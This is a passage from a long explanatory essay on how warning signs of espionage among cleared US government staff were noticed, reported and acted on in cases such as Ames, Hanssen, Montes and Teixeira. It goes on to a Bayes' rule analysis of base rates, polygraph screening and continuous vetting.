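A DIA agent interviewed Montes on 13 November 1996, about seven months after the report. She assumed at first it was a routine background check and relaxed when she realised it was about the shootdown. Other officials confirmed her account of the meeting, and the agent could not substantiate the colleague's suspicions. A full reinvestigation from September 1996 to March 1997 also found no security concerns. In May 1997 the DIA gave her access to another secret programme.

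Montes's colleague was right that something was wrong, but the facts he reported did not establish it. They were mostly about one weekend, and once Montes had accounted for it, there was little left to investigate. A DIA agent traced another warning about her, made at a different time, to a different employee, who was on loan to the FBI and did not like her.

After her arrest in September 2001, investigators found lines from Shakespeare's *Henry V* in her cubicle, about a king who learns of a plot by interception. She said they referred to her double life. Before the arrest, anyone who saw them would probably have taken them for a joke about an intelligence analyst's job.

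### Personal crises in the PERSEREC database

In Herbig's account, a personal problem builds up over some months, and then a particular event makes espionage seem like the solution. A person going through a divorce, for example, may cope until another legal bill arrives.

Up to 39 of the 209 offenders had a trigger of this kind. Sixteen had a conflict at work or in their personal lives, 16 were in an immediate financial crisis, five separated from a partner, and two faced a threat to themselves or their families. The next table covers other events, excluding money problems, in the six months before the spying began.

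| Reported event | Offenders | Share of 209 |
|---|---|---|
| Marital problems | 20 | 10% |
| Start of an extramarital affair | 20 | 10% |
| Separation or divorce | 19 | 9% |
| Relocation | 13 | 6% |
| Engagement or marriage | 11 | 5% |
| New partner | 10 | 5% |
| Living apart from a partner | 8 | 4% |
| Death of a relative or close friend | 7 | 3% |
| Diagnosis of a terminal illness | 5 | 2% |

A person such as Ames can appear in several rows, so the rows cannot be added together. The true figures are probably higher because published accounts will have omitted some events, especially quiet ones such as a bereavement.

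Even so, no event in the table affected more than a tenth of the offenders. Unless many divorces went unreported, an employer who watched for them would have missed at least nine in ten spies. The table also includes happy events such as engagements, which few people would think of as warnings.

As with debt, Herbig gives no matching rates for ordinary employees, so the table cannot show whether any of these events is more common among spies. A fair comparison would need to cover the same six-month period and people of similar ages.

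### Help and suspicion

The value of these signs depends on what an employer does about them. A manager who offers counselling or time off to someone whose marriage is breaking down does little harm if that person is loyal, and will probably do some good, but reporting the same person as a possible spy may damage an innocent person's career. Most troubled employees are loyal, so signs that justify offering help can be far too weak to justify an investigation.

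Dolce's account is a fair argument for offering employees help. An employer has good reasons to support someone whose wife is dying, even if no one is thinking about espionage, and support might have prevented some of Dolce's spying. Proper treatment for Ames in 1983 would also have been worthwhile, though it might not have stopped him, since he blamed his debts for his first approach to the KGB.

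Offering Montes help would not have stopped her from spying. She described her working conditions as superb, said the DIA treated her well, and had no personal crisis she wanted to escape. She spied because she believed it was right. An employer who relied on signs of distress would have had no reason to approach her.

Traits and moods are very weak evidence against a particular person. Ames, Hanssen and Montes were all loners, but so are many people who choose to analyse documents for a living. About one American in ten has a personality disorder, far more than will ever spy. Impressions also depend on the observer. The supervisor who found Hanssen strange was comfortable enough with his work, and people outside the Pentagon who dealt with Montes rated her lower than her own managers did.

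Specific conduct is a better basis for action. A colleague can report that Hanssen told a Soviet defector a secret, or that Montes gave false information on a form, without judging anyone's character. A manager can then correct the behaviour or limit the person's access without having to believe that the person is a spy.

Combining counselling with security monitoring is difficult. The CIA's medical office assessed Ames without seeing the security office's memos about his drunkenness, which would have given the counsellor a more accurate picture of his drinking. But employees who expect a counsellor to exchange files with security have a strong reason to avoid counselling. Shaw and Sellers note that co-workers already keep quiet about troubled colleagues for fear of ending someone's career.

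## How often signs were noticed, reported and acted on

Shaw and Sellers suggest that co-workers keep quiet about troubled colleagues. If so, many warning signs will never reach a security office. For a small number of well-documented American cases, reviews and court records show whether anyone noticed, reported or acted on each sign.

### Ten cases

Aldrich Ames, Robert Hanssen, Ana Montes, John Walker and Edward Lee Howard are five of the ten. The others are:

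- Jonathan Pollard, a Navy intelligence analyst who spied for Israel until his arrest in 1985;
- Earl Pitts, an FBI agent who sold secrets to Moscow between 1987 and 1992;
- Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who did the same from 1994 to 1996;
- Jinchao Wei, a sailor on the USS Essex, whom federal agents arrested in 2023 for selling naval information to a Chinese intelligence officer;
- Korbein Schultz, an Army intelligence analyst arrested in 2024, who sold documents to someone he believed was linked to the Chinese government.

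Each entry in the table gives the furthest stage a sign reached while the person had access to secrets. The table leaves out anything investigators found once they had a suspect. "Present" means the sign existed but no public account names anyone at work who saw it. "Noticed" means someone at work saw it. "Reported" means word of it reached a supervisor, a security official or a partner agency. "Acted on" means the employer responded in any way, however weak.

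| Case | Foreign contacts | Money or debt | Access to data | Attitude and conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | Present | Present | Unknown | Unknown |
| Howard | Absent | Unknown | Absent | Acted on |
| Pollard | Present | Present | Acted on | Noticed |
| Ames | Reported | Acted on | Noticed | Acted on |
| Hanssen | Present | Reported | Reported | Acted on |
| Montes | Present | Absent | Unknown | Acted on |
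| Pitts | Present | Present | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nicholson | Acted on | Present | Present | Unknown |
| Wei | Noticed | Present | Unknown | Unknown |
| Schultz | Present | Present | Unknown | Unknown |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. Wei's foreign contact counts as noticed because he told a fellow sailor that the approach was obviously espionage. The sailor advised him to delete the contact, but Wei carried on and earned at least $12,000. Howard's foreign contacts count as absent because he approached the KGB only after the CIA had dismissed him.

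A sign was present in 26 of the 40 entries. People at work noticed 13 of those signs, 10 reached someone in authority, and employers acted on 7. Three of the seven responses helped expose a spy: the inquiry into Ames's money, the one into Pollard's documents, and a routine polygraph test in late 1995 in which Nicholson seemed to be hiding foreign contacts. After Nicholson's test, investigators matched his bank deposits to his trips abroad, as they had matched Ames's deposits to his lunches.

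The other four responses all concerned conduct, and none uncovered any spying. The CIA sent Ames to a counsellor and dismissed Howard, the FBI suspended Hanssen over a physical altercation, and the DIA interviewed Montes. Employers acted on conduct more often than on any other sign, probably because a drunk or angry employee is a problem for a manager whether or not the employee is spying. In Howard's case the response made things worse. In September 1984 he told CIA staff that he had once sat near the Soviet consulate in Washington and thought about going in, but the CIA did not tell the FBI.

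Ten cases are too few for reliable rates. Even if the 26 signs were a random sample, the true share that someone noticed could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The sample is far from random, because several of these spies are famous for their employers' mistakes. Only eight of the ten fall within the period Herbig studied, and they make up 4% of the 209 offenders in that study.

The count also depends on how thoroughly each case was investigated. Inspectors questioned the colleagues of Ames and Hanssen at length, and the table has no unknown entries for either man. People at work noticed seven of their eight signs, but only six of 18 in the other eight cases. This is probably because nobody has questioned the colleagues in those cases as carefully, though Ames's and Hanssen's colleagues may have been unusually observant. The table therefore probably understates how often people at work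 notice signs.

### Cash in a dresser drawer

Hanssen's money is one of the three signs in the table that someone reported and nobody acted on. In August 1990 Mark Wauck, an FBI agent in Chicago, heard that his sister Bonnie, Hanssen's wife, had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in Hanssen's dresser drawer. Wauck told a supervisor there about the money and other incidents he found suspicious.

Wauck and the supervisor now remember their conversation very differently. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General concluded that Wauck had said enough to justify some follow-up. The supervisor readily dismissed his concerns, partly because no FBI rule required anyone to pass such information on. The FBI also had no office responsible for collecting unfavourable reports about its own agents.

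Cash in a drawer is weak evidence because people keep it for many reasons, but a follow-up would only have needed to establish its source. Hanssen explained his spending with invented stories about family wealth and successful investments, which an investigator could have checked.

An inquiry in the autumn of 1990 would have come too late to save Motorin and Martynov, the two KGB officers Hanssen had betrayed in 1985, but it might have stopped much of his later spying. He was still working for the KGB at the time, collected another $12,000 in December 1991, and began spying again in 1999.

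Nine months before Wauck's report, a CIA employee reported Ames's spending. That report was no more conclusive than Wauck's, and the CIA handled it slowly, but it went to a counterintelligence office with an investigator who could look into it. Wauck had reported to a supervisor who had no instructions for dealing with what he said.

### The reinvestigation of 1996

The FBI reinvestigated Hanssen only once, in 1996, 20 years after he joined. The FBI later conceded that the reinvestigation had raised several "red flags" that nobody resolved. The Inspector General's public summary does not describe them, so outsiders cannot judge how serious they were.

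The procedure made it unlikely that anyone would resolve them:

- The investigators who gathered the information could not see Hanssen's personnel file, security file or credit reports.
- They mainly interviewed references whom he had supplied.
- They did not interview Hanssen.
- They had no duty to analyse what they found or to recommend further inquiries.

The FBI personnel specialists responsible for reinvestigating employees lacked the training to assess common problems. The Inspector General found that Hanssen's cursory reinvestigation was typical.

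No supervisor had recorded Hanssen's security breaches in his files, so giving those files to the investigators would have helped less than it might seem. Credit reports might have been more useful, because his spending regularly exceeded his income. In July 1993 he had asked his mother for $10,000. But he was not in contact with the Russians in 1996, so a check of only his behaviour at that time could have missed the spying.

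Hanssen told the Inspector General that a meaningful financial disclosure programme would have deterred him more than any other security measure. He had a motive to blame weak security, but the claim fits his behaviour, since he was relaxed enough to deposit KGB cash in a bank account under his own name.

### Why colleagues report some things and not others

Wauck did report what he had heard, which is unusual. In *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern*, a PERSEREC study, Wood and Marshall-Mies (2003) tried to find out why so few people report such information. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed security and management staff in 20 government agencies, and held focus groups with supervisors and employees.

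Nobody had precise figures, but the managers said that most reports came from employees about themselves, a few came from supervisors about their staff, and even fewer came from co-workers about one another.

People in the focus groups said that they would report a serious breach of security. They were much less willing to report drinking, debts or marital trouble, for three main reasons:

- They could not see how a colleague's private problems threatened national security.
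- They did not know which behaviour they had to report and which was left to their judgement.
- They feared harming the colleague or suffering repercussions themselves.

One supervisor said of personal matters, "You don't want to play God." This reluctance is partly reasonable, because most people with personal problems are loyal. Wood and Marshall-Mies recommended a short list, with examples, of behaviour that staff must report because it clearly endangers secrets. They also recommended confidentiality for anyone who asks for it, and did not suggest dropping the reporting rule.

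Their study records what people think they would do. Two Navy cases they describe suggest that the line between a clear breach and a grey area is less obvious at the time. Colleagues of Jerry Whitworth, a member of John Walker's spy ring, saw him monitor and copy a sensitive communications line without permission. They also saw classified papers in his locker and knew that he took such material home. These were plain breaches, but his colleagues assumed he was trying to keep up with his work, and none of them reported him.

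Pollard's supervisor also thought at first that Pollard was just a bad employee. He had caught Pollard lying about dealings with another government agency, Pollard's work was late, and Pollard was requesting so many Top Secret documents that logging them had become a burden for the clerk. The supervisor decided to get rid of him. He suspected a security problem only when a co-worker reported seeing Pollard carry a package of Top Secret material out of the building late on a Friday and get into a car with his wife.

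The co-worker reported a single act, at a known time, that was hard to explain as part of Pollard's job. Investigators could check the report, and they found that he was regularly removing large quantities of secret documents.

Reporting can also get someone help. Jeffrey Carney, a convicted spy, said in a prison interview that he might have stopped for a while if someone had told a supervisor he was struggling. He may have been shifting some of the blame, but Dolce's account of spying during his wife's illness also raises the possibility that a report could have helped.

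### Known offences that never reached the security system

Colleagues' silence is part of the problem, but officials also often fail to pass on what they already know. *Personnel Security Underreporting* (Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2019), another PERSEREC study, measured how often this happened in the Defense Department.

They started with databases that record serious events, such as positive drug tests and arrests, for other purposes. They then searched the department's security clearance system for an incident report about each person on a relevant subject. For most events, the report had to fall within one, two or six months. For Army criminal investigations, which the database lists only by year, they accepted any report from the same year or the next.

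Between 65% and 99% of events had no matching report, depending on the event and how strict the matching rule was. The table uses the loosest rule, so its rates of unmatched events are the lowest the data allow.

| Event | Cases | With a matching report | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged sexual assault | 9,523 | 1,786 | 81% |
| Army criminal investigation | 78,484 | 26,515 | 66% |
| Positive drug test | 64,918 | 6,065 | 91% |
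| Arrest | 687 | 98 | 86% |
| Arrest warrant | 118 | 7 | 94% |
| Protection order | 182 | 19 | 90% |
| Discharge for alcoholism | 2,957 | 564 | 81% |
| Discharge for drugs | 20,875 | 7,308 | 65% |
| Discharge for criminal misconduct | 27,368 | 5,388 | 80% |

For warrants and protection orders, Dickerhoof and colleagues give a minimum of 86%, but their own counts produce the higher figures shown here.

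When someone tests positive for drugs, the laboratory sends the result to the person's command within six days, so the commander does not have to notice anything or inform on a friend. Yet more than nine in ten positive tests led to no security report within six months. Reports were more common for people the services later discharged over drugs, which suggests that commanders wait until they see a pattern or have decided to remove someone.

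The events behind these figures were mostly crimes or drug use, and almost everyone in the sample was in the military, so the figures do not measure how often colleagues fail to report a suspected spy. Dickerhoof and colleagues could not tell whether commanders had dealt with cases locally, or whether the missing reports had harmed security. But if a failed drug test usually goes no further than the commander, a colleague's vague unease about someone's foreign friends is unlikely to get further.

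### Jack Teixeira's unit

Jack Teixeira, who worked in computer support for an Air National Guard intelligence unit in Massachusetts, posted secret documents to an online chat group until the FBI arrested him in April 2023. No foreign service recruited him, but his case is useful because his colleagues had received modern training on insider threats and worked under the current reporting rules.

According to unit memos that prosecutors filed in court, superiors told him in September 2022 to stop taking notes on classified intelligence, and in October to stop his "deep dives" into it. In January 2023 a colleague again saw him reading intelligence unrelated to his job.

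The Air Force Inspector General's report, released that December, found that members of his unit knew of as many as four incidents. A smaller group knew more and deliberately withheld the details from security officials because they feared the officials would "overreact". The Inspector General concluded that if any of them had come forward, security staff would probably have restricted his access and shortened the leak by several months. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

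The unit also made unusual access easy. People on the night shift could work unsupervised, and nobody monitored what they printed.

Whitworth's colleagues had explained away what they saw, whereas Teixeira's recognised that something was wrong, warned him and wrote some of it down. They were better at noticing the signs, though one unit is not enough to establish a trend. They were no better at telling the people who could have cut off his access. They feared an overreaction, a concern very similar to the one supervisors had described to Wood and Marshall-Mies 20 years earlier.

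### Continuous vetting

The US government now relies less on people to pass information along. Continuous vetting repeatedly checks cleared staff against criminal, terrorism and financial databases and public records. When a check produces an alert, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) decides whether it is valid and worth pursuing, according to Biometric Update. Investigators then gather the facts, and adjudicators may work with the employee to resolve the problem, or suspend or revoke the clearance.

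The latest official figures are in the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees US government vetting. Continuous vetting covered 78% of the vetted workforce between April and June 2026. People in national security posts were already enrolled, so those not covered were mainly staff in less sensitive jobs. At the end of June, DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions. The council still rated progress on managing risk as "Poor" because improvements to continuous vetting are late.

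| Measure | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| People whom DCSA continuously vets | About 4.18 million | Fiscal year 2025 |
| New actionable alerts per 100 people enrolled | About 1.13 a quarter | Published for late 2025 |
| Follow-up cases awaiting investigation | Rose from 9,000 to 27,000 | April to June 2026 |
| Alerts that led to suspension or revocation | Not in the quarterly reports | |

The first figure is from DCSA's *Mission Fact Sheet Personnel Vetting* (2025) and the second is from an earlier report by the Performance Accountability Council. Together they imply about 47,000 new actionable alerts a quarter. Jones, in *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, measured the bars on an official chart and got a similar figure of roughly 50,000 for the last quarter of 2025. That was down from a peak of about 125,000 in the quarter before, and the council has not explained the drop.

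An actionable alert contains information that is new to the government and needs review. It may concern a minor matter, and it is not a finding against the employee. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* reports a backlog of follow-up cases, which shows that alerts lead to work for investigators but doesn't show what they conclude.

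Without the outcomes, nobody outside the government can tell how useful the alerts are. DCSA estimates that the system finds problems three years sooner than reinvestigations did for high-risk posts, and seven years sooner for moderate-risk ones. Finding problems earlier helps with arrests and debts, but neither figure measures how well the system finds spies. Contractors complained in September 2026 that unresolved alerts were preventing some employees from moving to new jobs, according to ExecutiveGov. DCSA said it was collecting more information on how it resolves alerts.

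Government vetting figures in general should be read with some caution. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked 305 clearance statistics from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024. It found 63% of them inaccurate or incomplete (*Personnel Security Clearances*, 2025).

Continuous vetting removes one weakness that PERSEREC found, because an arrest record can reach DCSA even if a commander doesn't report it. But it can find only what someone has entered in a database. For example, a system that checked the Treasury's reports of large cash transactions could have flagged Ames's $13,000 deposit in 1985. It could not have detected the cash in Hanssen's drawer, Wei's conversation with his shipmate or what Teixeira was reading. Someone would also have had to take the alert seriously, and the CIA considered Ames's transactions unimportant when it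 saw them in 1990.

### How investigators identified the spies

Warning signs exposed only a minority of the ten. The table shows what first pointed investigators towards each person.

| First lead | Cases |
|---|---|
| A defector or source with knowledge of the foreign service | Howard, Pitts, Hanssen |
| A colleague's report | Pollard, Ames |
| Intercepted messages | Montes |
| A relative | Walker |
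| A routine polygraph test | Nicholson |
| Not clear from public accounts | Wei, Schultz |

In three of the eight cases where the first lead is known, that lead was a warning sign noticed by a colleague or examiner. The true number may be lower, because an agency with a source inside a foreign service has a strong incentive to leave the source out of its official account and credit detective work instead.

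Foreign sources could identify spies who had shown few warning signs at work. Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer who defected in August 1985, described a former CIA trainee who had sold secrets, and the CIA recognised him as Edward Lee Howard. Howard escaped FBI surveillance the next month and fled to Moscow. In 2000 a Russian source supplied material from the KGB's file on its spy in American intelligence. It included a tape on which FBI agents expected to hear the CIA officer they suspected, but they recognised Robert Hanssen's voice.

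A source's word may not be enough for a conviction, so the FBI sometimes tests a suspect with an undercover approach. It learned about Pitts from a Soviet official who had introduced him to the KGB. By then Pitts had been inactive for about three years. In 1995 FBI agents posing as Russian intelligence officers contacted him, and over the next 15 months he sold them secrets. His wife reported her suspicions to the FBI soon after the operation began.

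The same method can catch a volunteer on the first attempt. In March 2025 the FBI received a tip that someone had emailed a friendly foreign government offering it secrets. An undercover agent replied, and in May the FBI arrested Nathan Laatsch, a computer specialist in the DIA's Insider Threat Division. Prosecutors say he copied classified material by hand at his desk and carried the notes out in his clothing. The FBI might never have learned of the offer if the email had gone to a government that wanted the secrets.

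Relatives may know far more than colleagues, but they also have more to lose. Barbara Walker had known for years that her husband was a spy when she called the FBI in November 1984, long after their divorce. The agent who interviewed her noticed that she had been drinking and filed her account without recommending any action. It was easy to dismiss as the accusation of a bitter, heavy-drinking former wife, but she could describe how he delivered documents to the Soviets. A supervisor read the account early the next year, and the FBI arrested John Walker that May.

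Montes's case shows how a weak report can become useful later. By the late 1990s the FBI knew from intercepted Cuban messages that Cuba had an agent in Washington, but not who it was. In 2000 some of the details reached the DIA agent who had interviewed Montes in 1996 after a colleague reported her. He searched the DIA's records for employees who matched and recognised her name. The colleague's report had proved nothing by itself, but the DIA had kept a record of it, whereas the FBI never recorded Wauck's report.

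## Why most people who show a sign are innocent

The colleague who reported Ana Montes in 1996 was right about her, but the DIA could not have known that when the report arrived. Most people whom colleagues report are loyal. How seriously to take a report depends on both the sign and how rare spies are. Anyone who judges by the sign alone will usually overestimate the chance of guilt.

### Bayes' rule

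Bayes' rule gives the chance that someone who shows a sign is a spy. It combines the share of spies in the group (the base rate) with how often the sign appears among spies (the detection rate) and among innocent people (the false-alarm rate).

In words, the rule divides the number of spies who show the sign by the number of people who show it, guilty or innocent. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

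chance of guilt = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose an organisation has 5,000 staff, two of whom are spies, and that 60% of spies and 5% of innocent staff show a certain sign. These numbers are invented, because the case records give no false-alarm rates.

| | Show the sign | Do not show it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Innocent staff | 249.9 | 4,748.1 | 4,998 |
| Total | 251.1 | 4,748.9 | 5,000 |

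The fractions are averages over many such organisations. About 251 people show the sign, of whom about one is a spy and 250 are innocent. The chance that any one of them is a spy is 1.2 / 251.1, or 0.5%. That is about 12 times the chance for a randomly chosen employee, which is 1 in 2,500.

People often hear that 60% of spies show a sign and wrongly conclude that 60% of the people who show it are spies.

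In this example, a lower false-alarm rate helps far more than a higher detection rate. If every spy showed the sign, the chance that someone showing it is guilty would rise only to 0.8%. If instead the false-alarm rate fell from 5% to 0.5%, that chance would rise to 4.6%. So a specific act, such as repeatedly searching a case system for one's own name, is stronger evidence than a common trait like moodiness, even if few spies commit the act.

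### How rare spies are

Two spies in 5,000 is probably far too many for an ordinary cleared workforce. An early version of PERSEREC's database covered 117 Americans who spied between 1945 and 1990, or two to three a year. The authorities arrested eleven Americans for espionage in 1985, a record year, according to PERSEREC. By comparison, 4,249,053 people held US security clearances in fiscal year 2015, down from a peak of 5.1 million in 2013, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*.

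Herbig counted 67 offenders who began between 1990 and 2015, or about 2.6 a year. If each spied for ten years, about 26 were active at any one time, or roughly 1 in 165,000 cleared people. Ten years is a generous assumption, since the authorities intercepted a quarter of them before they passed anything. If the authorities catch only a tenth of all spies, the true figure is nearer 1 in 16,500. At that base rate, the sign in the example would flag about 1,400 people for every spy.

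The estimate is crude because some of the 67 may have held no clearance and nobody knows how many spies go undetected. The rate must also vary widely within an agency, because foreign services want some secrets much more than others. For example, a CIA branch that handles Soviet sources is a better target than the payroll office.

Nowrasteh (2021), in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, counted 1,485 identified spies on American soil between 1990 and 2019, including people who were not cleared staff. In an average year, about 1 in 13.1 million people born in the United States and 1 in 2.2 million born abroad committed such an offence and were identified. "Spy" has a broad meaning here, since about two-thirds of the offences against the government were breaches of the arms export law. Many of the 172 offenders born in Mexico had sold weapons, mainly to drug cartels and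 other criminals.

On these figures, foreign birth makes someone about six times as likely to be an identified offender. But 1 in 2.2 million a year is about 1 in 73,000 over 30 years, so an investigator who treated birthplace as a sign would suspect tens of thousands of innocent people for each offender. Nowrasteh's figures cover the whole population, and the rate is probably higher among people with valuable secrets. It would have to be thousands of times higher before an employer could infer much about one person from birthplace.

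### Starting from a known leak

The probability that a given suspect is guilty starts much higher once investigators know that secrets have leaked and who had access to them. The 1991 list of CIA employees with access to the lost Soviet cases had 198 names. If exactly one of them was guilty, each had a 1 in 198 chance of being the spy, or about 0.5%, before anyone considered their habits. In the earlier example, a person reached 0.5% only after showing the sign.

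Now suppose that one of the 198 shows the same sign. The arithmetic is easier with odds. The likelihood ratio is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 60 / 5 = 12, and Bayes' rule becomes:

odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

The odds that a given person on the list was recruited start at 1 to 197. If that person shows the sign, the odds become 12 to 197, which is a chance of 12 in 209, or about 6%. About ten innocent people on the list would show the sign too.

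A second sign of the same strength multiplies the odds by 12 again, but only if it is independent of the first. Two signs are independent if, among innocent people, those who show the first are no more likely than others to show the second, and the same is true among spies. Many of the standard signs are not independent. For example, a divorce can leave an innocent person in debt, drinking more and short-tempered at work.

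Suppose that 50% of the innocent people who show the first sign also show the second, because one event caused both, and that 60% of the spies who show the first also show the second. The second sign's likelihood ratio is then only 60 / 50 = 1.2.

| Evidence against one person | Starting from 2 spies in 5,000 | Starting from 1 spy in 198 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.04% | 0.5% |
| One sign | 0.5% | 5.7% |
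| Two signs that share a cause | 0.6% | 6.8% |
| Two independent signs | 5.4% | 42% |
| Three independent signs | 41% | 90% |

An investigator who mistook the two related signs for independent ones would put the chance of guilt at 42% when it was about 7%. Investigators make the same error when they count repeated reports of one fact as separate evidence, such as when three colleagues each mention a person's expensive house.

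To be 95% sure that a particular person on the list of 198 was the spy, investigators would need evidence that, taken together, was about 3,700 times as likely if that person was the spy as if they were innocent. In Ames's case, the match between his bank deposits and his meetings with a Soviet diplomat could plausibly provide most of that evidence, because an innocent person's deposits would hardly ever follow such a pattern.

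All of this assumes the spy is on the list. If investigators are only half sure of that, every starting chance in the last column is half as large.

### The shortlist in the Ames search

The real search was much less orderly. The joint CIA and FBI team picked 29 of the 198 for priority attention. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, all its members conceded that the choice was more art than science. The CIA members knew many of the people on the list, and they looked for problem officers or those with "just some kind of vibes about them". The FBI members knew hardly any of them and chose mainly by access.

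Ames was on everyone's list, and high on several, because he had access and unexplained money. That is only weak evidence for the team's judgement, because 29 names drawn at random would have included the spy about 15% of the time, and some members suspected other employees more.

The team planned to interview the people on the long list and to polygraph those still employed who had not taken a test since 1985. A CIA psychologist reviewed some employees' medical files. When the team interviewed Ames on 12 November 1991, it asked only routine questions about how papers moved and who attended which meetings. He twice volunteered that he had once left his safe unlocked, with case histories and the combinations of other safes inside. He seems to have been offering an innocent explanation for the losses. His admission made the team more suspicious, though an anxious and honest officer might have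 mentioned the same thing.

After that, the team investigated Ames in much more depth than the other suspects. It compiled a career chronology and ran a comprehensive records search only for him. He was also the only one of the 29 whose finances it examined, apparently because he was the only one already known to have unexplained wealth.

This was a sensible use of a small staff, but it meant the team could not tell how many of the other 28 had unreported contacts or large cash deposits. Not knowing this would have mattered a great deal if the evidence against Ames had been weaker, because almost anyone will look suspicious if investigated enough.

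In a separate inquiry in the late 1980s, the CIA followed up vague information that the KGB had a source in one office. An investigator reviewed the access of 90 employees and reported ten suspects in October 1988, but complained of "so many problem personalities" that nobody stood out. Even if one of the ten was a spy, nine of the other 89 employees, or 10%, were innocent people who looked suspicious. That is twice the false-alarm rate in the illustrative example. The figure rests on one investigator's judgement in one office, but it is useful because real false-alarm rates are scarce.

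Tips about a spy can be false alarms too. In October 1991 a CIA officer abroad passed on a report, supposedly from a KGB officer, that a Soviet-born CIA employee was working for Moscow. The joint team temporarily changed its priorities to pursue the report. The CIA later concluded that its officer had probably made up the whole story for money or to advance his career, and he resigned.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

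The best-known calculation of this kind concerns the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council committee calculated what would happen if the government tested 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies. The committee considered two ways of setting the test, one to catch most spies and the other to avoid flagging most innocent people.

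| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Likelihood ratio of a failed test | 5 | 51 |

The last two rows are calculated from the committee's counts. Under the sensitive setting, investigators would have to find eight spies among 1,606 people. Under the strict one, the test would classify more than 99.5% of employees correctly and still miss eight of the ten spies. That accuracy means little when spies are rare, because a test that passed everybody would be right 99.9% of the time.

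The committee assumed a more accurate test than the research supports. It drew on 57 studies, most of low quality. In all of them, examiners asked about specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and in four they then asked general questions like those used in screening. Screening is harder, because an employee may not be sure whether a careless remark at a dinner counts as revealing secrets to an unauthorised person. The committee also found evidence that truthful people whom others believe guilty may react as liars do, and some laboratory evidence that liars can train themselves to pass.

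Under the strict setting, passing a polygraph provides little reassurance, because it lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from 0.10% to 0.08%. The CIA's investigators suspected Ames less after he passed in 1991. Whether they were right to do so depends on how often the agency's examiners failed people, and the public record does not give that rate.

Doctors also screen healthy people with imperfect tests, but rarely for very rare conditions, and then they usually have a more accurate follow-up test for people who test positive. The National Research Council found no follow-up test like this for the polygraph. It advised agencies that screen with the polygraph to treat a failed test only as a reason for detailed investigation, never as grounds for action against an employee. Congress later told the Department of Energy, whose laboratories had prompted the study, to revamp its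 polygraph programme in light of the findings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009).

A good second check can make a weak first one useful. In the illustrative organisation, the 251 people who showed the sign could have their financial records reviewed. If that review raised doubts about 90% of spies and 1% of innocent people, and was independent of the first sign, it would leave about one spy and two or three innocent people under suspicion. Each would then have roughly a 30% chance of being guilty. The committee thought combining checks this way should work in theory, but it found no serious research on the approach.

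### The officer the FBI pursued instead of Hanssen

While Robert Hanssen was still free, the FBI spent years investigating Brian Kelley, an undercover CIA officer. Kelley had broken the case of Felix Bloch, a State Department official suspected of spying for Moscow, and someone had warned the Russians about that investigation. Kelley told CBS News in *To Catch A Spy* that only about seven people at the CIA had known about the investigation and that the FBI had ruled out the other six.

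Ruling out six of seven people proves the seventh guilty only if the spy is one of the seven. Hanssen worked for the FBI, which never opened even a preliminary inquiry into one of its own employees as part of that search. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General criticised the FBI for this, though it found the choice of suspect understandable at first. In 1999 Thomas Kimmel, a senior FBI agent, urged his superiors to look inside the bureau. He recalled hearing that the responsible official was 99.9% sure it had no spy. Someone that sure would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1,000 to think it as likely as not that there was one.

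The investigators searched Kelley's house and found a hand-drawn map he used for jogging in a park where the FBI had seen Russian officers. They thought the marks on it showed where he left documents. He lived a tenth of a mile from the park, and Hanssen lived even closer.

They then gave Kelley a polygraph under a false pretext, and he passed. They also sent a man to his door who posed as a Russian agent and offered him an escape route. Kelley reported the visit to the FBI the next morning. According to his lawyer, the team thought he had passed because he could beat the polygraph, and had reported the visit because he had seen through the trick. The lawyer was on Kelley's side, but the team did later confront Kelley as a spy, which is consistent with this account.

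Under Bayes' rule, passing a polygraph must count in a suspect's favour if spies fail it more often than innocent people do. At the sensitive setting in the polygraph calculation, 20% of spies and 84% of innocent people pass, so passing should have cut the odds that Kelley was a spy to about a quarter of their previous value. If the team expected spies to pass as often as innocent people, the test had no value and the team had no reason to give it.

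David Szady, who ran the investigation, defended it by pointing out how little was known against Hanssen. He asked whether anyone would conclude that a man was a spy because he had hacked into a computer or paid $75,000 for work on his house. He was right about base rates, but the same reasoning applied to Kelley's map, and the team did not use it there.

The FBI confronted Kelley in August 1999 and threatened him with charges that carried the death penalty, according to his lawyer. Agents told his relatives, friends and colleagues that he worked for Russia. The Week's *Brian Kelley, 1943–2011* reports that they took his daughter, who also worked for the CIA, into an interview room and told her that her father was a spy, and that the CIA suspended him for 21 months. About eight of the 25 or so investigators believed he was telling the truth, CBS News reported. The FBI's 70-page report to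 the Justice Department left out their doubts and presented his guilt as certain.

Kelley went back to work at the CIA after the tape of Hanssen's voice cleared him.

### Angleton's hunt for moles

James Angleton, who ran CIA counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, is an example of an investigator who started with far too high a base rate. He was convinced that the KGB had agents high in the CIA. According to Royden's article in the CIA's own journal, *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"* (2011), Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected in 1961, encouraged this belief.

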